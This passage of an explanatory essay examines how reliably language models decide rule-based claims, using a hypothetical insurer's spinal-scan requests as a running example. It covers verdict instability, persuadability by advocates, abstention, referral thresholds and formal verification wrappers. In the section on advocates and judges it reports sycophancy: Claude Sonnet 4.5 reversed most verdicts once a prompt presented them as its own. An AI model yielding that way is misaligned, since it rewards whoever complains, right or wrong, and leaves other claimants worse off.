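A 59-year-old with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence should pass. R is false because the licence is missing, and S is false because the applicant is a year too young, but V is true because 1,000 hours is just enough. With 999 hours, the applicant would fail. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the 1,000-hour applicant in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer each time. Simpson and colleagues think the models that failed treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age.

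The full test had 225 cases. Each model received the text of the rules and a list of labelled facts, so it did not have to search a file for them. In 99 of the cases, the rules were real British naturalisation requirements on knowledge of English and of life in the UK. The leading models tested made no mistakes on those. The failures were in cases under the spacecraft statute and an invented insurance clause modelled on London construction policies.

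In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. In the other seven, it rejected someone who qualified. It got those seven wrong again in each of ten reruns, so taking a majority vote would not have helped. Prompting the model to evaluate each exemption independently reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but also produced 20 wrongful approvals.

Most of these failures soon disappeared. In April, with the same prompt and under the same model name, Claude Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right. GPT-5.4 had missed two of 58 insurance cases in March and now missed none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, got 60 spacecraft cases right, down from 62. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at a low reasoning setting and 19 at its default setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. The three set-ups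 that made mistakes all approved the same claim, which the policy excluded.

Aethis's rule engine made no mistakes on these cases, but that is weak evidence because its own encoded rules defined the right answers. A fairer test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks that Aethis did not write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right in 92% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 93%, compared with 95% for a hybrid in which Sonnet extracted facts for the engine. GPT-5.4 scored much lower, mostly because of the format of the prompt. The hybrid's lead over the Claude models was wider on hearsay, where a legal definition has several parts that must all hold. It got 45 of 47 hearsay cases right, compared with 39 for Opus and 35 for Sonnet alone.

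Simpson and colleagues did not give any of these cases to people. A claims officer reading an insurance clause with five levels of exceptions would probably make mistakes too. The study therefore shows that models make mistakes with such rules, but not that they make more than officers do.

### Finding the facts

In most of these experiments, somebody had already found the facts. The accident case came with another judge's findings, the war-crimes appeal with a statement of agreed facts, and the spacecraft cases with labelled values. The officer who handles the spinal scan has to find the facts in the file.

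Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, come closer to this situation. They tested models on the work of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. The models had to read 101 cases and extract procedural facts such as the date of the appeal, the fee paid, and whether the appellant had notified the other side. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions and 98.1% on dates, amounts and similar details. Ordinary code then calculated the deadlines.

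These impressive figures support using a model as a reader. But the models worked from a description of each case's facts, which is tidier than a real file. When an exam case did not mention a formal requirement, such as a power of attorney, the system treated it as met. That is sensible in an exam, but with the spinal scan it would mean assuming that the patient had gone to physiotherapy. None of these experiments tested whether a model detects missing or contradictory documents as reliably as an experienced officer does.

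### Writing the judgment

Karp and colleagues also gave three models the 2025 exam for people who want to join the Chamber. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a reasoned judgment on a set case. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and must make no fundamental errors. The official examining committee marked the models' papers and gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 4 Sonnet 30, and the small Polish model Bielik 8.

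All three scored zero for their use of legal provisions, although they could search statutes and past rulings while the human candidates relied on memory. Claude cited articles that do not exist, and GPT-4.1 misidentified the legal issue. Claude's ruling was largely correct, but legal reasoning counts for much more of the exam score than the outcome. The experiments with federal judges, by contrast, scored the outcome. Posner and Saran also read GPT-5's explanations in the accident case and found them clear and accurate, but each was only a paragraph long.

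Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, so their marks are weak evidence of what a current model could do. *Magis-Bench* (2026) is a newer test, with 74 questions from recent Brazilian exams for judges. None of the 23 models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, reached 70% of the available marks, though newer models have been released since.

Four language models graded *Magis-Bench* and ranked the candidates almost identically, but a human examiner might have given different marks. When Karp and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark the three failed Polish papers, it gave them between 85 and 90 points. In *AppellateGen* (2026), which tests models on writing appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases that a model had marked. The correlation between their marks and the model's ranged from 0.45 for consistency with the facts to 0.77 for consistency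 of the verdict. If the *Magis-Bench* graders were too generous, as GPT-4o was, the best models did worse than their scores suggest.

### A comparison on real files

Posner and Saran give good reasons for using invented cases. A published judgment may have been in a model's training data, published cases are not representative of all disputes, and often nobody can be sure what the right answer was. An insurer's files would largely avoid the first two problems, because they are private and include the routine requests that never reach a court.

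Suppose the insurer takes a random sample of new scan requests, leaves the files as disordered as they arrived, and randomly assigns each request to an officer or a model. It puts all the decision letters in the same format so that independent reviewers can assess each verdict against the file without knowing who made it. Before they see a verdict on medical necessity, the reviewers write down every answer they would accept, so that a reasonable use of discretion does not count as an error.

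The study would need far more decisions than the 13 that judges made under Wyoming's rule. If officers wrongly decide 12% of requests and the model 8%, as in the hypothetical example used earlier, the number of files that each must decide is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 880

With that many, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

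The insurer should also track denials through appeal, where new evidence may emerge and someone with the power to overturn the verdict considers it. Appeals cannot replace the reviewers, because patients do not contest wrongful approvals, and some give up after a wrongful denial. The study would be safer if the insurer recorded the model's verdicts but applied only the officers' verdicts on the same files. But patients would not appeal a model's denial that never took effect, so the insurer would have to ask an appeal body to rule on those cases as well.

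## Are their verdicts stable, and do they know when not to decide?

A trial on real files would give the insurer an error rate for its model, but the insurer could learn little from that average about individual cases. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs in which GPT-5.4 selected research papers for a review, with nothing changed between them. Of the 316 papers that belonged in the review, the first run found 261 and the second 262, but 29 of those papers were found in only one run. If they had been valid scan requests, approval for 29 patients would have depended on which run the insurer used.

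A model can also score well on average and still favour whichever side writes better, or answer when it should refer the case to a person.

### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured instability on 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had a model change the names and condense each appeal into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They asked each of three models every question 20 times at temperature zero.

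A model's stability on a question is the share of runs in which it gives its most common answer. If it picks one party 14 times and the other 6 times, its stability is 14/20 = 70%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if even one run differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

An unstable question can still get the same answer in most runs. If s is the share of runs that give the more common answer, the chance that two runs disagree is 2s(1 − s). That is 42% when s is 70% but only 9.5% when one run in 20 differs, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini were close to the lower figure.

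A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. Since the real judges had also disagreed, either answer may have been defensible, but a losing party can still object to losing by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe a Virginia judge who settled a hard child custody case with a coin toss. The state's supreme court permanently removed the judge from the bench. Instability also benefits anyone who can resubmit a claim. If a model approves a weak claim in one run out of ten, a claimant who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰), provided the runs are independent.

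### Why temperature zero does not fix this

Answers vary at temperature zero mainly because the other requests on a shared server affect the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore how the sums are rounded. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch of requests, but that the user doesn't control which batch a request joins.

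Such small differences matter only when two options are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on word probabilities close to 0 or 1 but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model writes out its reasoning, one changed word can alter everything that follows.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), this method has begun to appear in the software that runs models. The insurer should use it, because an appeal body could then reproduce a verdict exactly. But the result in a close case would be just as arbitrary, because a slightly different wording could still reverse it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reworded the question in about 30 items based on European human rights cases, without changing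 the facts or the legal authority. This changed between 14% and 23% of the verdicts of five small open models.

### Newer models and human deciders

The newest figures on legal questions are in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). Suttle and Lillis gave models the facts of 15 split appeals without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 95% to 97% of runs, depending on how much reasoning it could do, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 89% to 93%. The least stable small model did so in 71%. These are percentages of runs, so they are not comparable with the 10.6% of questions on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at least once.

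Tests outside law also suggest that current models are fairly steady. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted to leaving files unread, and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of 774 items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models on grading written answers. GPT-6 Luna was consistent in 71 of 82 repeated judgments. The decision model Jev changed about 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers over five passes, and only where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

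People are inconsistent too, as the research on noise showed, but it is hard to measure how often one person would decide the same case differently, because a judge may remember it. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares similar bail cases in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate ruled the same way on two similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The cases were not identical, and the court data left out details such as how violent an assault had been, so some of the differences in rulings were probably justified. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative, since those omissions affect both figures. It supports the argument for using one decider instead of many, even if that decider is sometimes inconsistent.

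Repeated runs can also help the insurer decide which claims to refer to an officer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models whose verdicts on a moral dilemma varied between runs were more likely to change their verdict when researchers altered the description. The correlations were modest, from 0.23 to 0.49, and the models are now old. The insurer could run each claim five times and refer it if the verdicts differ, but this would miss consistent mistakes like those that Simpson and colleagues found with the spacecraft statute.

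### Advocates and judges

The patient's doctor may send the insurer an argument along with the file. Suttle and Lillis tested how much a model's verdict depends on who wrote the argument. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. For each trial, a program picked one argument per side, always by different models, and gave both to 20 judge set-ups, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. This produced about 24,000 verdicts.

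The program assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should win about half its contests if the judge ignores the quality of advocacy. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n contests before a judge, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

It is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. If one won 75 of 100 contests, it would be 0.25.

All 20 set-ups were persuadable. The stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge, when averaged over all pairs of advocates. In the most unequal pairing, the range was 63% to just over 90% across all judges, and 66% to 79% for the largest commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1).

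A decision-maker should be open to some persuasion. A hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the result, and good judges change their minds when an argument supplies a fact or legal point they had missed. If the doctor points out that the policy accepts a supervised exercise plan, the model should take that into account. But it should not approve the scan because another doctor made the same point more elegantly, since patients with good writers on their side would then get more scans.

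To separate content from style, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. If weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have helped them catch up. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but never by a statistically significant amount. In another test, an advocate with the summary beat the same model without it in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin. Content therefore has some effect, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the stronger advocates' advantage came from style. There is also no comparison yet with human judges, who may be just as easily swayed. Two law graduates who compared pairs of the arguments agreed on the better one in only 100 of 180 pairs.

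The order of the arguments should not affect the outcome. When Suttle and Lillis reversed it, between 11% and 58% of outcomes changed, though some would have changed on a rerun with the order unchanged. Without arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher reasoning setting gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could differ in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 15% of cases. The 11% of its outcomes that changed when the order was reversed may therefore be ordinary instability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher setting, the same calculation gives at most 6%, but 18% of outcomes changed, so the order probably did matter.

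A low persuadability score can also be a bad sign. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but reversing the arguments changed 58% of its verdicts. When given only the argument for the side it had decided against, it switched 82% of the time. It apparently couldn't identify the stronger of two arguments.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. It changed its answer in 11% to 18% of trials when given only an argument against its earlier verdict, but in 55% to 66% when the prompt also presented that verdict as its own. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, which comes from training models to be helpful. An insurer that let this model reconsider its own denials would reverse many of them, right or wrong, for patients who complained, and none for patients who didn't.

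The insurer could test for such faults with cases whose right answer it knows. *Jagged Judges* (2026) points out that known answers make it possible to tell whether a change of verdict under pressure corrects an error or introduces one. The model should change its verdict on the scan in response to a newly submitted physiotherapy record, but not a more insistent letter.

### When the right answer is missing

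Demir tested whether models abstain when they should, using CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must choose which of five holdings (points decided by a court) the passage cites that case for. Demir added a sixth option to every item, that none of the holdings was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

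The six generative models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the items where no option was correct. Four decision models, which return a probability for each option, did so in 30% to 61%. The table shows some of the results, including how often models wrongly abstained when the correct holding was an option.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
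| Jev | Decision | 30% | 26% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 57% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 86% | 2% |

Jev was the most cautious, but it declined a quarter of the items it could have answered. Gemini 3.8 Flash arguably did better overall, with slightly more wrong choices but far fewer needless abstentions. The generative models were mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do better. Replacing a holding also creates only one kind of gap. In practice there are others, since a later court may have overruled the case or the file may lack a document.

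Demir also accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed, and sent the other items to a person. On the 3,720 items compared, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Suppose a wrong citation is k times as bad as a needless review. Per 100 items, the total harm is then 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair, so the pair does less harm if k is above about 1.08. The pair is the better choice for legal research, because a false citation can get a lawyer sanctioned, whereas a needless review wastes a few minutes.

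### The referral threshold

The same reasoning gives a rule for when a model should decide a claim. Let p be the probability that its verdict is right, L the cost of an error and R the cost of referring the case to an officer. Deciding costs (1 − p)L on average, and referring costs R. The model should therefore decide only if (1 − p)L < R, which means

p > 1 − R/L

If a referral costs $300 and an error $5,000, the threshold is 1 − 300/5,000 = 94%.

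The rule works only if the model is calibrated (right about as often as its stated probabilities imply), so that its stated probability can be used as p. Suppose the stated probability is 95% but the model is right only 85% of the time. The insurer lets the model decide, expecting errors to cost 0.05 × 5,000 = $250 a case. They actually cost 0.15 × 5,000 = $750, which is $450 more than a referral.

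Demir observed this kind of overconfidence in a pilot with 1,000 items. Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence, which averaged 91% when the model chose a holding although none was right. Demir also measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. It was 0.29 for GPT-6 Luna, against 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models.

But calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% for every claim is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't help the insurer choose which claims to refer. For that, the probabilities must be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. A badly calibrated model that meets this condition can still be useful. When Demir discarded GPT-6 Luna's answers with a stated confidence below 90%, its wrong choices fell to about the level achieved with a decision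 model's veto. But finding a cut-off that works requires cases with known answers.

The threshold should also depend on the cost of each kind of error. If a needless scan costs the insurer $1,000 and a wrongful denial does the patient $5,000 worth of harm, the threshold would be 70% for approvals and 94% for denials, rather than 94% for both. An insurer that counted only its own losses would set the threshold for denials much too low.

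The calculation also assumes that the officer is always right. If officers wrongly decide 12% of the cases they receive, a referral costs 300 + 0.12 × 5,000 = $900, and the threshold falls to 82%. The overconfident model, at 85%, would then be the cheaper choice. Officers would probably make more mistakes than that on referred cases, which tend to be hard.

### Thresholds on new cases

Demir chose thresholds on a random 30% of the items and tested them on the other 70%. This guards against a threshold that only suits the cases used to choose it. But both groups came from the same collection, and the insurer's future files may come from new clinics, use different forms or involve new treatments. Missing records are a particular worry because Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer, according to a study by Shankaranarayana and colleagues that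 Demir cites.

The model may also change. Simpson and colleagues saw accuracy shift within a month under the same model name. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing any replacement model on a fixed set of cases from the same field before relying on it, because adjusting the old scores cannot always correct for the change.

To test whether a threshold holds, the insurer would have to fix the model version, the prompt and the threshold, then apply them to later claims, including some from clinics that supplied none of the earlier ones. Independent reviewers would decide a random sample of the claims above the threshold without seeing the model's verdicts. Reviewing only the claims the model refers wouldn't measure its accuracy on those it decides alone. A sample of 100 claims would probably be enough to detect the overconfident model, which would make about 15 errors instead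 of the expected 5. Distinguishing 93% accuracy from 95% would take about 1,000 claims, and the insurer would need a new sample whenever the model, the policy or the forms changed.

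## What a formal check on a verdict proves

Some companies offer a verification wrapper that seems to give more assurance about an individual verdict than an average error rate can. It translates the policy and the verdict into logic, then proves that the verdict follows from the policy. The proof is rarely wrong, but its value depends on the accuracy of the translation, which another language model usually produces.

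### From policy to proof

Suppose the insurer's model drafts a letter approving the spinal scan because the patient has had pain for 56 days, has tried physiotherapy and needs the scan. Let D be the number of days of pain. Let T mean that the patient has tried other treatment, N that the scan is medically necessary, and A that the policy covers it. A formal check of the letter has three steps.

1. A person or a model translates the policy into a rule: A is true exactly when D > 42, T and N are all true.
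2. A model translates the letter. Its premises become D = 56, T and N, and its claim becomes A.
3. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, looks for a case in which the rule and the premises are true but the claim is false.

No such case exists, because the premises meet every condition of the rule. The solver has therefore proved that A follows, and the wrapper passes the letter. The proof rules out every exception, including any that a test on sample cases could miss.

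The approval is still wrong, because nothing in the file shows that the patient went to physiotherapy. The model misread the file, and the solver worked from the letter. But the wrapper was sound, because soundness means only that whatever a checker approves follows from the formal rules it was given.

Suppose the rules in step 1 are faithful to the policy 98% of the time, and the facts that reach the solver are faithful to the file 97% of the time, independently of the rules. With a perfect solver, the probability that the whole chain is faithful is

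P(faithful chain) = 0.98 × 0.97 × 1 = 0.9506

or about 95%. No improvement to the solver can raise this figure, because the solver already contributes a factor of 1. Independence matters little here, since the answer lies between 95% and 97% however the two kinds of error are related. It matters much more what the 98% counts. If it is the share of individual rules that are right, and a verdict depends on ten of them, the probability falls to 0.98¹⁰ × 0.97, or about 79%.

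An unfaithful translation doesn't always make the verdict wrong. Recording 55 days of pain instead of 56, for example, has no effect because both figures exceed 42. But if step 1 leaves out the treatment condition, the check will pass every letter that omits it.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing company, sells a wrapper of this kind. Its *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, "provable assurance" and "mathematically rigorous guarantees", and recommends the service to companies in regulated industries.

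A customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and rules. The customer can then inspect, test and correct them. A fidelity report links each rule to the sentences it came from and scores how accurately and completely the rules represent the document. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and claims. The service compares their translations, and the solver tests each claim. The table shows how the main results apply to the scan.

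| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises | 56 days of pain, treatment tried, scan necessary; the letter approves |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them | 35 days of pain; the letter approves |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | 56 days of pain, nothing about treatment; the letter approves |
| Impossible | The premises contradict each other or the rules | The letter gives both 35 and 56 days of pain |
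| Translation ambiguous | Too few models agree on the meaning | One model counts home exercises as treatment and another does not |

AWS is much more careful in its documentation than in its advertising. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the translation "may contain errors", and the solver's result is reliable if the translation is correct. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree. Even with a score of 1.0, the models could all have made the same error, such as mistaking a referral for a course of physiotherapy.

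AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the service reports its findings but does not block anything, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to send the letter. The same page warns that the service might accept a student's claim to a late homework deadline based on a fake doctor's note, if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake.

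The insurer could easily have this problem. Suppose a letter approves the scan based on a physiotherapy record "in the name of another patient". If the policy has a variable for completed treatment but none for whose treatment it was, the translation may set T to true, and the solver will then return "valid". The service would probably list the phrase about the other patient as untranslated, and AWS advises customers to treat such text as a warning. An insurer whose software checked only for the word "valid" would approve the scan.

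Wrong units and missing rules can also cause errors. In an example from AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, the translation turns two years of employment into two months. A similar slip could turn 20 days of pain into 20 weeks and make an ineligible patient appear eligible. AWS tells customers who get an unexpected result to check the translation first, because the fault is usually there.

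### The meaning of 99%

The announcement doesn't define its accuracy figure. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work on the service at AWS, report a similar figure for it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. They call this figure soundness, but unlike logicians, they define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals.

In their main test, the service had to decide whether answers about written policies were valid. At its default setting, which requires all three translating models to agree, it approved 179 answers, and 10 of those approvals were wrong. It declined to approve another 1,510. Soundness on this definition was

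1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

Of the 179 answers that Amazon's service approved, 10 were wrong. That 5.6% error rate is the relevant figure for someone who receives an approved answer. The definition also lets a checker score well by approving very few answers, and one that approved nothing would score 100%. Amazon's service approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, about 15%.

Some of the ten errors may be mistakes in the test's answer key. The rest almost certainly come from translation, since the solver's part is mathematically sound.

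Requiring the models to agree reduced wrong approvals. With a single translation, the service made 27 wrong approvals out of 344, or 7.8%, compared with 5.6% at the default setting. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, judging the answers directly, did nearly as well. Its approvals were wrong 7.3% of the time, and it recognised 55% of the valid answers, compared with 15% for the default setting. With so few wrong approvals, the difference between 5.6% and 7.3% could be chance. For an insurer, the formal check would therefore mean rewriting or referring many more letters in return for a modest reduction in wrong approvals and a record of the rules behind each approval.

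Another example from An and colleagues shows how that record can be valuable. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and wants to enter a park in the low season. A chatbot answers that this is not enough. Paying in the ordinary way would cost $35.75, so the answer looks right, and both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 accepted it. But the solver found that the visitor could pay less by using credits, which are worth a dollar each and which the park sells for 60 cents. Using them reduces the visitor's discount, but with 15 credits the total is $35.34.

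Even this result depends on how someone read the policy, which charges a 10% tax on the "final expense". The calculation applies the tax to what the visitor spends, including $9 on credits. If the tax applied to the full admission fee instead, every way of paying would cost more than $35.40, and the chatbot would be right. The solver can search all the combinations of credits and discounts, but the park has to specify which amount is taxed.

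### One hundred tax cases

Tax law gives a better idea of how much translation contributes to errors, because a calculation has one right answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested whether models could calculate the tax to the nearest dollar in 100 invented cases. The cases fell under nine sections of the US tax code, which the test's creators had edited to remove ambiguity.

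In the direct method, a model read the law and the case and gave a figure for the tax. In the translated method, it wrote both as a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules and facts, and a Prolog engine calculated the tax. If the program failed to run properly or took longer than ten seconds, the system gave no answer. Here the engine computes the verdict instead of testing one, but like a wrapper, it depends on the translation.

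Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each method would cost a company that took responsibility for its mistakes. The company pays the full excess if the method overstates the tax. It pays 20% of any shortfall, but only if the shortfall is more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the tax owed. If the method refuses to answer, the company pays $270, the average cost of filing a return.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Wrong among answered | Cost per case |
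|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | 44.0% | $6,432 |
| o3, translated | 75 | 15 | 10 | 16.7% | $47 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | 24.0% | $299 |
| GPT-5, translated | 53 | 13 | 34 | 19.7% | $123 |
| GPT-5, two matching direct answers | 73 | 9 | 18 | 11.0% | $219 |
| GPT-5, expert-written law and examples | 86 | 9 | 5 | 9.5% | $16 |

With translation, OpenAI's o3 answered more cases correctly, and its remaining mistakes were far less expensive. The direct method's 44 wrong answers cost an average of about $14,600 each. With translation, the ten refusals account for $2,700 of the $4,743 total, which leaves an average of about $136 for each of the 15 mistakes. Some of those mistakes may have cost nothing, because the formula ignores small understatements.

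Translation reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 24 to 13 but also lost 23 right ones, so the error rate among the cases it answered fell only from 24% to 19.7%. That rate was lower when GPT-5 calculated the tax directly twice and answered only if the two figures matched, a method that uses no formal logic. But the method's few mistakes were expensive, and its cost estimate is very uncertain, at $219 plus or minus $270.

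The Prolog engine presumably ran all 13 of GPT-5's wrong programs correctly. A program can be logically flawless and still leave out a deduction or treat a married couple as two single people. The system refuses to answer when a program doesn't run, but nothing flags a program that runs and misstates the law.

The best result in the table came when GPT-5 had to translate only the facts, because experts had already written the statutes in Prolog. It also received the five most similar cases with their expert translations, which showed it how to express facts in the terms the rules used. It got 86 cases right and 9 wrong, and refused 5. Excluding the cost of the refusals, each mistake cost only about $25. The experiment can't separate the effect of the expert-written rules from that of the examples. It also leaves out the cost of the experts' work, which an insurer could spread over every claim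 under the same policy.

Some legal questions can also be answered without a full calculation. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, May 2026) gave newer models the same expert-written rules and tested them on tax amounts and yes-or-no questions. Translation into Prolog helped every model on tax amounts, raising GPT-5.2 from 73% to 87.5% and GPT-4o from 10% to 82%. Direct answers were better on yes-or-no questions, where Gemini 3 Pro got 95% right directly and 87% through Prolog.

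The difference was largest for questions about concepts, such as whether somebody is a dependant. GPT-5 answered 90% of these correctly on its own and 81% through Prolog. This suggests that, for the insurer, translation is more useful for counting days than for deciding whether home exercises amount to treatment.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues also found signs that the test was in the models' training data. Given several versions of a case, the models could often pick out the original wording. To check whether this had inflated the scores, the researchers changed amounts and dates in both the rules and the cases. Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy on tax amounts fell from 58% to 50% when the models answered directly, but only from 83% to 80% when they used Prolog. This is good evidence that a rule engine loses less accuracy when the law changes, provided that somebody updates its rules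 correctly. In this test the researchers updated the rules themselves, and the same rules defined the right answers, so errors could come only from translating the facts.

### Proofs about the rules themselves

Formal methods are most useful before any patient applies. The insurer can use a solver to check whether its encoded rules could approve a patient whose pain lasted less than six weeks, or whether adding a treatment record could turn an approval into a denial. These checks involve only the rules, so a misread patient file cannot affect the result.

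*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) introduces CIV-Bench, a test of such questions with 832 invented sets of clinical rules. Each set has a safety property, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. In 612 sets, some combination of circumstances violates the property. The solver found all 612 violations, raised no false alarms, and took about three milliseconds per set.

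GPT-5.5 also found every violation from the same rules without a false alarm, though it took about six seconds per set. A strong model can therefore match a solver's results on rules of this size. But when GPT-5.5 reports no violation, the evidence for that answer is the model's past accuracy, while the solver has ruled out a violation in every combination. Testing 1,000 random inputs per set missed 43 violations, because some appeared only after a particular sequence of visits. Three physicians who reviewed 30 of the sets found 16 of the 20 violations by majority vote.

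The researchers also encoded three published guidelines, then made a second version of each with a realistic copying error. A guideline on feverish infants forbids sending a baby home if any of several markers is high. When the encoding left out one blood count, the solver produced an example of a patient who would be wrongly discharged, a 22-day-old with a high count and otherwise normal results. In a guideline on severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, the error was an "and" in place of an "or". A claims department could make either mistake when encoding a policy.

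To find such an error, however, someone must first state the property that the rules should have, as a physician did for CIV-Bench. If one person writes both the rules and the property from the same misunderstanding of the policy, the solver will prove that the two agree. The checking software can also be faulty. During the study, the researchers found that their program had briefly reported rules as safe when the solver had run out of time.

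In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026), two trainee clinical psychologists settled four safety checks for mental-health chatbots. One check requires a reply to somebody in crisis to include a recognised source of help. The checks are rules that use sixteen facts about a conversation. The researchers used a solver to prove seven properties of these rules and separately checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts.

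A language model supplies fifteen of those sixteen facts, and Lyu and colleagues say that the model's faithfulness limits the guarantee. After the psychologists revised the rules and the researchers reworded the questions put to the model, the system blocked 16% of replies to 500 borderline but mostly harmless prompts, up from 6%. Of the 50 additional blocks, 44 came from changes in the facts the model reported and only 6 from the new rules. The model had begun to leave one fact undetermined in some conversations, and the system treats an undetermined fact as the more dangerous possibility. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged, and most of the others gained a line advising the user to seek professional help.

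None of this contradicted the proofs, which covered every combination of facts but not whether the model would report the right one. The formal structure made the problem easy to trace, because the researchers could run the old facts through the new rules, and the new facts through the old rules, to see whether the facts or the rules had caused the change.

Compared with a language model acting as judge, the formal system did better in some respects and worse in others. The judge, given the same rules in words, called for a crisis helpline in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one. The formal system never made this mistake, because it uses ordinary code to search for the helpline numbers. But where the psychologists saw no need for a helpline, the formal system raised a false alarm 48% of the time, compared with 28% for the judge. The exact rules prevented errors about whether a reply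 contained a helpline, but they could not make the model better at recognising a crisis.

### A truthful certificate

An insurer that attaches a certificate to each formally checked approval could truthfully write something like this:

> This approval follows from version 12 of our encoded scan policy if the pain has lasted 56 days, the patient has tried other treatment and the scan is medically necessary. A language model took the first two facts from the doctor's letter and the physiotherapy record, and a clinician supplied the third. We did not check whether the documents are genuine. Independent reviewers examined 300 randomly chosen approvals that had passed the same formal check and found 6 wrong.

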